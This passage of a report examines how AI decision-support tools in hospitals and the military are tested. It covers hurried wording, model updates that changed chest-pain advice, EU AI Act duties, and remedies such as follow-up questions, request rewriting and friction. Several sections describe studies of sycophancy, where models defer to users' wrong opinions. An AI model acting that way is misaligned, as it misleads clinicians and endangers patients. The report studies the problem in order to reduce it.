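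The evidence for the first step is good. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic changed people's habits. The last step is a forecast, but the chest-pain trial offers some support for it. The doctors had only two treatment questions to answer, yet they used ChatGPT to look up guidelines, get advice on the patient, check their own beliefs, ask about newer drugs and compare treatments. Goh and colleagues hadn't set any limits on how they used it, but a developer who had tested only one of those uses would have missed most of what the doctors did.

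Weak testing in the military also predates chatbots. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

Splitting the work between companies probably makes these requests harder to anticipate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that commercial models inside military systems may not have been tested enough for reliability. Their example is Anthropic's Claude, which is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System. They give no test results to support this concern. But a gap in testing could arise because the company that trains a model may not know what an officer will ask it, while the company that builds the military product knows the task but has less control over the model.

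### Stress that is hard to reproduce

No ethics committee would let researchers endanger a patient to see what a frightened doctor types. Researchers have to use simulations instead, which have the limits that Cohen and colleagues described, because participants know that nobody can die.

Emergencies are also hard to study because they arrive without warning and the people handling them have no time to take part. Anyone who can take part is therefore not under the same pressure at that moment. Being watched may change how people behave, too. The doctors in the chest-pain trial worked on a video call with a researcher present. Goh and colleagues suggest this may be one reason they didn't find the bias against Black female patients that an earlier study with the same videos had found.

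The US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress project, cited by Probasco and colleagues, explored how stress affects people who must combine large amounts of data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to test decision-support systems in time-pressured scenarios and on simulated "military ranges". These exercises could reproduce deadlines and a heavy workload, though perhaps not fear.

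Stress is hard to reproduce, which explains why there is so little evidence about stressed users. But that is a poor reason for not testing hurried wording, which can be done without putting anyone under stress. With suitable privacy protections, a hospital could save the requests that staff type during its worst shifts, remove the patients' details, and send the requests to a new model later.

### Models that change after the test

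A model can answer a request correctly in testing and fail on the same request a year later because the company has updated it. In a study by Goh and colleagues, the right answer to the first question was to give the patient a full dose of aspirin and send them to the emergency department. ChatGPT recommended this when the researchers prepared its advice in April 2023, and it gave similar answers when they repeated the prompts up to August 2023. When they sent the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead.

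Before seeing any advice, 62% of the doctors had chosen that slower option and 12% had chosen the right one. The 2023 advice corrected this common mistake, but the 2024 advice would sometimes have confirmed it. A hospital that read the trial and adopted ChatGPT in 2024 would have been relying on results from a system that no longer behaved the same way.

Goh and colleagues don't report how often the answer changed, and rarer changes are harder to notice. If a new version gives the worse advice in 10% of its replies, someone who sends the request five times has a 59% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would have to send it 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the worse advice at least once. A hospital would need to repeat this test for every important request after every update, and would first have to know that an update had happened.

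### Tests that developers do run

Some developers do look for these failures. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations and grades replies against criteria written by doctors. Some criteria reward a model for seeking missing context or expressing uncertainty, so the benchmark avoids part of the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. But it grades the next reply in an existing conversation, and language models helped write many of those conversations. It can't show whether a patient would answer the model's question or act on its advice.

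Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included a sycophancy test on prepared conversations and an early measurement from real ones. Real conversations contain wordings that no tester would invent, but a general measure of sycophancy doesn't show how often a doctor's wrong opinion changes the model's diagnosis.

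Google's SymptomAI study came closer to real use because people described their own symptoms. CAE's trial and Joint Activity Testing measured how well people performed with the AI. A developer would need to combine these approaches to learn how a hurried user's own words affect the final decision.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text after the changes of July 2026. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, providers must:

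- evaluate the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse"
- consider the knowledge and training that users are likely to have, and the context in which they will probably use the system
- test the system before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance
- design it so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it
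- make sure that it performs consistently throughout its life.

A hurried or incomplete request to a free-text tool is arguably normal use rather than misuse, because such requests are what the tool will normally receive. A company that sells software to emergency departments would struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen rushed questions. But the Act leaves room for weak tests, because a provider could choose a sensible measure and threshold and then apply them only to clear, complete requests.

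These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers had planned to start them on 2 August 2026 but postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
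| Products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

According to the recitals published with the European Union's amendments, a type of system can also stay on the market without meeting the new requirements if it was lawfully there before the relevant date and its design does not change significantly. Replacing the language model inside a tool would presumably count as a significant change, but a series of small updates might not, even though the chest-pain prompts suggest that updates can alter the advice.

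The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that recommends targets or courses of action to a person.

Medical-device rules already address use error, which is a user's action or failure to act that leads to a result the manufacturer and user did not expect. EU law requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of such errors, taking into account users' training and where they will use the device. In the United States, the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 representative users from each distinct user group carry out critical tasks in realistic conditions.

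A test with 15 people can reveal a confusing button, because most of them will press the wrong one. It is less likely to reveal an uncommon phrasing that draws bad advice. If one user in ten would phrase a request that way, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 15 will do so. If one user in a hundred would, the chance is about 86%. The recommendation to test with 15 people also applies only to software that FDA regulates as a device.

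## Remedies and the evidence for them

Because no test will find every wording that leads to bad advice, developers and hospitals also need ways to limit the harm from that advice. They can change the request before the model answers it, change the model, change what the user sees, or change how the organisation uses the tool. Researchers have tested many of these remedies, but rarely with users under real pressure.

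### Forms and follow-up questions

The simplest way to stop users leaving out facts is to give them a form. A required field for how a headache began would have made the second user in the Oxford trial tell GPT-4o whether it started suddenly. But twelve fields at five seconds each add a minute per patient, and a nurse in a hurry may type anything to fill a required field. A form also misses facts its designer didn't think of. Researchers have mostly tested language models on free text, so there is little direct evidence of how much a form would help.

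A model that asks questions can adapt them to the patient, as doctors do when they take a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis.

A language model could also gain a lot by asking for missing information. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), researchers tested Qwen3-30B on three sets of medical questions without letting it ask for more information. It scored 58% to 69% with limited information about the patient and 86% to 91% with full information. Asking perfect questions and getting true answers could therefore add 22 to 28 percentage points.

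The best evidence that real users would get some of this benefit is Google's SymptomAI study, in which the chatbots that drew out more information were more accurate. Drawing out more information makes the conversation longer, so the tool needs to choose its questions well.

*MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that chooses questions by expected information gain, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

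H = −Σ p log₂ p

The invented hospital tool assigns probabilities of 0.46 to the ward, 0.38 to intensive care and 0.16 to discharge, so H is 1.47 bits. The table compares two questions the tool might ask. Each middle column gives the chance of a "yes" if that column's destination is the right one.

| Question | Ward | Intensive care | Discharge | Expected H after the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
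| Is the patient's oxygen level falling? | 20% | 80% | 5% | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| Does the patient have a cough? | 50% | 60% | 50% | 1.46 | 0.01 |

The tool should ask about oxygen. A "yes" would raise intensive care to 0.75, above the 0.70 threshold for an ordinary shift. A "no" would raise the ward only to 0.62, so the tool would need to ask another question. A weakness of the measure is that it treats all uncertainty alike, although confusing intensive care with the ward is more dangerous than confusing the ward with discharge.

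Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether current models ask for more information when appropriate. They showed GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients. Each model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or hand the case to a doctor. The models were not told how much evidence remained.

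At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When the models already had all the evidence, Qwen still asked for more in 50% of cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. Asking at that point isn't always a mistake, because a real doctor could order a further test, but a tool that asks in half of such cases would use up a lot of staff time.

Yang and Wu also compared the facts Qwen selected with randomly selected facts, in 105 cases where it had requested more information. Qwen then gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time with its own selection and 57.1% with a random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Its rate of correct diagnoses did not reliably improve. Selecting the facts may therefore have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without increasing how often it was correct. The test was also easier than real use, because Qwen selected from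 a list of available facts and the patient's record always supplied the answer.

### Rewriting the request

If wording affects the answer, a tool can reword the request before answering it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement.

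Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements drew more, especially when the user sounded convinced. The researchers then tested three remedies on the statements. The figures are estimates from their statistical model, and lower figures mean less sycophancy.

| Remedy | Sycophancy estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
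| A separate model rewrites it first | −0.55 |

The separate rewrite worked best but is probably the slowest, because one model has to finish before the other can start. The experiment can't show that rewriting makes advice more accurate, since the questions had no clear answers.

In a hospital, rewriting a user's statement as a question could remove useful information. If the tool turned a specialist's "I think this is intensive care" into "Should this patient go to intensive care?", it would lose an opinion that should have changed the recommendation. A better rewrite would keep the opinion and attribute it to the specialist. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had only a small effect, smaller than telling the model not to be sycophantic. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a substantial reduction in sycophancy from a similar change,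 so the benefit probably depends on the model or the task.

Rewriting can also change the facts, as it did in some of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' cases, and a live tool would have no doctor checking each rewrite.

A fixed template leaves less room for errors caused by phrasing. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, asked the medical model MedGemma 4B about chest X-rays in several equivalent wordings, and its yes-or-no answer changed in 15.6% of cases. When they put every question into the form "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", the rate fell to 12.4%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.6%. The paper gives quite different starting rates for this model in different places, so the size of the reduction may not hold elsewhere. A template like this also suits only simple questions, not ones such as "Where should this patient go next?"

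Giving the model good evidence doesn't remove the effect of framing. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), models answered positively and negatively framed versions of patients' questions using the same expert-selected medical documents, and the framing still influenced their answers.

### Leaving the wording to users

A hospital could instead teach its staff to write better requests. One common tip is to give the model a professional role, but a study of dental guidelines suggests that its effects are hard to predict.

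Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 yes-or-no questions about vital pulp therapy, which tries to preserve the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. They repeated every question over three days (31 October to 2 November 2025), with and without the instruction "You are an experienced endodontist" (a specialist in treating the inside of teeth). Their paper, *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, reports overall accuracy of 91% to 97%.

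| Model | Error | Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Accepting a statement the guideline rejects | 15.1% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Accepting a statement the guideline rejects | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rejecting a statement the guideline supports | 3.7% | 10.2% |

The role seemed to help DeepSeek but make Gemini too cautious. A dentist who followed Gemini's extra rejections might do a root canal on a tooth whose living tissue could have been saved.

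None of these changes within a model was statistically significant. Gemini's percentages fit an increase from 4 to 11 errors in 108 replies, from 12 questions asked nine times each, so a single question could account for the whole increase. The study therefore doesn't prove that roles do harm, but it gives a hospital good reason to test a role on its own model before recommending it. A dentist typing the instruction would have no way of knowing which effect to expect. Lim and colleagues found that an "expert" role partly protected proprietary models from wrong opinions, which adds to the case for testing each use separately.

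### Training and editing the model

Developers can reduce sycophancy by training a model on examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) did this with Google's PaLM models, which then followed users' incorrect opinions less often. The method worked best after removing examples with claims the model couldn't correctly label true or false. This training adds no delay when a doctor uses the tool.

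But reducing sycophancy can make a model too resistant to correction. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers found and removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Both sycophancy and the models' acceptance of corrections from reliable sources fell significantly. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of a similar problem.

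Whether it is worth training a model to accept fewer corrections depends on how often users are right. In a hypothetical example, a user disputes 100 of a model's answers. Before training, the model accepts 90% of right corrections and 60% of wrong ones. After training, it accepts 60% of right corrections and 20% of wrong ones.

| Users' corrections | Right answers before training | Right answers after training |
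|---|---|---|
| 70 right, 30 wrong | 75 | 66 |
| 30 right, 70 wrong | 55 | 74 |

Training a decision-support tool to resist users' corrections improves it when those users are usually wrong, but harms it when they are specialists who are usually right. A developer who measured only how often the model accepted wrong corrections would count the training as a success in both cases.

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero without making the models less responsive to real evidence. A plain instruction to avoid sycophancy reduced it moderately but sometimes backfired, much as the stabilising instruction helped Gemma but not DeepSeek-R1. Considering the opposite requires the model to generate more text, so the user would probably wait a little longer.

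A developer with access to a model's internals can also change how the model handles tone. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature inside MedGemma 4B that was active for formal questions, such as "Is cardiomegaly present?", and nearly inactive for casual ones, such as "Big heart?" The model tended to be more cautious when the feature was active. Switching it off cut the rate of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8% and added about 12 milliseconds. Combining this with the fixed template cut the rate to 9.2% but lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.1%.

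### Asking several ways and comparing the answers

A tool can also reword a request and check whether the answers agree. Suppose the hospital tool writes five versions of a doctor's request, and three answers recommend the ward while two recommend intensive care.

Taking the majority answer is less informative than it sounds. Assume for now that only these two options are possible, that each answer has a probability a of being right, and that the mistakes are independent. The probability that a majority of three to two is right is then:

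a³(1 − a)² / [a³(1 − a)² + a²(1 − a)³] = a

Two votes for intensive care cancel two for the ward, leaving one vote for the ward. If a is 0.65, the probability that the ward is the right choice is also 0.65. This is below the threshold for an ordinary shift, so the tool should ask for more information. After the bus crash, when the threshold is 0.40, it can recommend the ward and tell the doctor that two of the five versions favoured intensive care. If all five answers had agreed, the same assumptions would give a probability of 0.96.

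That 0.96 is probably far too high, because the mistakes are not independent. The same model writes all five answers. A rewording also keeps the facts the same, so if the doctor left out a blood result, all five versions leave it out too.

Suppose 20 out of 100 requests lack a crucial result, and the tool gives the same wrong answer to every version of them. For the other 80, each version has an independent 90% chance of drawing the right answer. A single answer would be right 72% of the time. This is what the check would find on average:

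| Split among the five answers | Patients | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 67.2 | 70% |
| 4 to 1 | 26.3 | Over 99% |
| 3 to 2 | 6.5 | 90% |

In this hospital, a unanimous answer is slightly less reliable than a single answer to a random request. If the tool abstained whenever its answers differed, it would give no answer for about 33 patients, although the majority answer was correct for nearly all of them. It would still give all 20 of its wrong answers. Real figures would be less extreme, but the check can only detect errors that depend on wording.

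A model's answers can also be consistent because it ignores the evidence. On one set of X-ray questions, MedGemma 27B changed its answer 9.4% of the time when the question was reworded, compared with 18.2% for MedGemma 4B. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger model still gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency seems to have come from guessing what X-rays usually show. MedGemma 27B was also the most stable but least accurate model in the triage tests by Gourabathina and colleagues.

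The tool can generate the five answers at the same time, so the delay need not be much longer than it takes to write the rewordings, but the hospital pays for all five answers. Disagreement among the answers is a useful warning that the wording matters. The tool should not present agreement as a confidence score unless someone has checked how often unanimous answers are correct.

Abstaining below a threshold has a similar weakness. The rule 1 − c/L sets the threshold, but it needs a trustworthy measure of confidence, and chatbots in the psychiatric triage study rated their confidence "high" on nearly everything. Letting the model decide when to abstain is not an easy solution either, because the three models Yang and Wu tested disagreed so much. When the researchers let Qwen ask questions or hand cases over instead of simply abstaining, it avoided some wrong diagnoses but also lost some right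 ones. Handing cases back also takes up doctors' time. If a tool returned 60 requests a day and each took five minutes, that would be five hours of work.

### Showing uncertainty on the screen

Well-calibrated confidence helps only if the user sees and understands it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several displays on 272 US adults, who judged whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 80% of the 40 cases.

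| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and a statement that it was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Advice and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Advice and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The display of accuracy for similar people was meant to show the AI's strengths and weaknesses. To produce it, the researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes and used that model to sort people into groups.

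The researchers chose the eight wrong recommendations so that the displays gave a suitable warning for four and false assurance for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the advice, those who saw either display were less likely to follow a wrong recommendation that came with a warning, but more likely to follow one that the display made look reliable. The overall benefit of the displays therefore depended on how often they were misleading. Participants also learned the right answer after every case, which nurses usually don't.

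How an AI displays its confidence also matters. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to ten customer emails. For each email, an AI ranked eight possible replies and showed its confidence in each as either a decimal number or a traffic light. The AI ranked the right reply second for two of the emails. The decimal number worked better for one of these and the traffic light for the other.

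| Confidence in first and second reply | Traffic lights | Right with numbers | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

A red light probably put people off the right reply. Two yellow lights suggested a tie and gave people a reason to compare the replies, whereas the numbers 0.57 and 0.43 seemed to favour the wrong one. Two yellow lights might be the better choice for the hospital tool's 0.46 and 0.38, if the designer set sensible boundaries between colours.

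Two emails are not much evidence, and the researchers couldn't explain a difference they also found for a third. The experiment had no group without a display, so it can't show whether either version was better than no display. Participants found the two versions about equally demanding. Markus and colleagues note that earlier studies of showing uncertainty also conflict, with some finding a clear effect on trust and others very little effect on reliance.

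Citing sources is another way to help users check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a model that cited passages from its sources. Nobody told them beforehand that some answers or citations were wrong. The model improved their accuracy, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

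### Making the user think first

Some designers use cognitive forcing, which deliberately makes advice harder to accept. In its simplest form, users must record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Markus and colleagues cite earlier research in which such measures reduced over-reliance, though people found them more tiring and less pleasant.

Studies of radiologists reading spine X-rays give some support for friction in medicine. In one design, the radiologist judged the X-ray before seeing any advice. In another, the tool gave its advice alongside two similar X-rays, one it had classified correctly and one it had misclassified. If the new X-ray looked more like the misclassified one, the radiologist had a reason to doubt the advice. Friction reduced inappropriate reliance without a loss of performance that the researchers considered unacceptable, and radiologists felt it fitted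 the way they worked. Explanations of the AI's reasoning often failed to correct inappropriate reliance.

The extra step takes time. In this invented example, an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. The step lowers the share of wrong advice that people accept from 50% to 35%, which prevents three mistakes. It also raises the share of right advice that they reject from 9% to 11%, which adds 1.6 mistakes, for a net reduction of 1.4. If recording a judgement takes 20 seconds, it adds about 33 minutes over 100 cases, or 24 minutes for each mistake in the net reduction. That may be worthwhile in radiology on a quiet afternoon but not when many injured patients arrive at once.

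No published experiment seems to have tested whether friction still works under genuine time pressure. In the drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, people followed less wrong advice when it arrived about a second later, but overall they did slightly worse than the AI alone. Users in a hurry might also learn to enter any first answer just to see the advice. And people can get an extra step wrong in an emergency, as happened with the repeated wrong button presses on the Vincennes.

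Still, some friction might have helped on that ship. If the system had required the officer advising Captain Rogers on air threats to enter the plane's altitude from his own screen before confirming the threat, the officer might have noticed that the plane was climbing, or he might have typed the number he had just heard. A twenty-second step would have used a twelfth of the time Rogers had after he learned of the plane, so a designer would need to limit the step to one fact that could change the decision.

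A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning clinicians to record a first judgement or not, with and without a tight deadline. It should also measure how long the first judgement takes and how often it matches the patient's chart, to detect clinicians who enter a meaningless answer just to move on.

### Training, limits and logs

An organisation can also change who uses a tool and when. Besides setting limits on when and where staff may use a decision-support system, CSET recommends that military commanders:

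- train operators in what the system can and can't do, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations
- certify units regularly
- appoint an officer to report mishaps and teach others about AI
- record the system's flaws and users' mistakes.

CSET bases these recommendations on its own analysis, without trials showing that they reduce errors. They are sensible, and the military already handles accidents in a similar way. But training could easily fail if it only warns people about automation bias, since someone who knows about the bias still has to work out which recommendation is wrong. Practice on realistic cases, some with bad advice and all with quick feedback, seems more promising. The quiz players improved at choosing between conflicting AI answers over several rounds, though answering trivia questions is very different from making decisions in intensive care. A hospital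 could introduce such training on randomly chosen wards first and compare their decisions with those on the other wards.

Limits on use are quicker to apply. A hospital could allow a tool to summarise notes but not to decide where to send a patient. It could also switch off the tool's free-text box in the resuscitation room. These limits only work if the software enforces them or staff have a practical alternative. Otherwise, a tired doctor may ask a chatbot on a phone, where the hospital can't see the request.

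An incident log records only the mistakes that people notice, and false reassurance can easily go unnoticed. A log of all requests could reveal such cases if the hospital linked each request to the patient's outcome. The log should also record the model version, the data the tool had at the time, its advice and the user's final decision.

The software can save all this without delaying anyone at the bedside, but someone has to review it. Reviewing 300 randomly chosen requests at five minutes each would take 25 hours. The hospital would also have to protect patients' privacy and convince staff that it would not use the log to punish them, because doctors who expect blame for badly worded questions may stop using a tool that records them.
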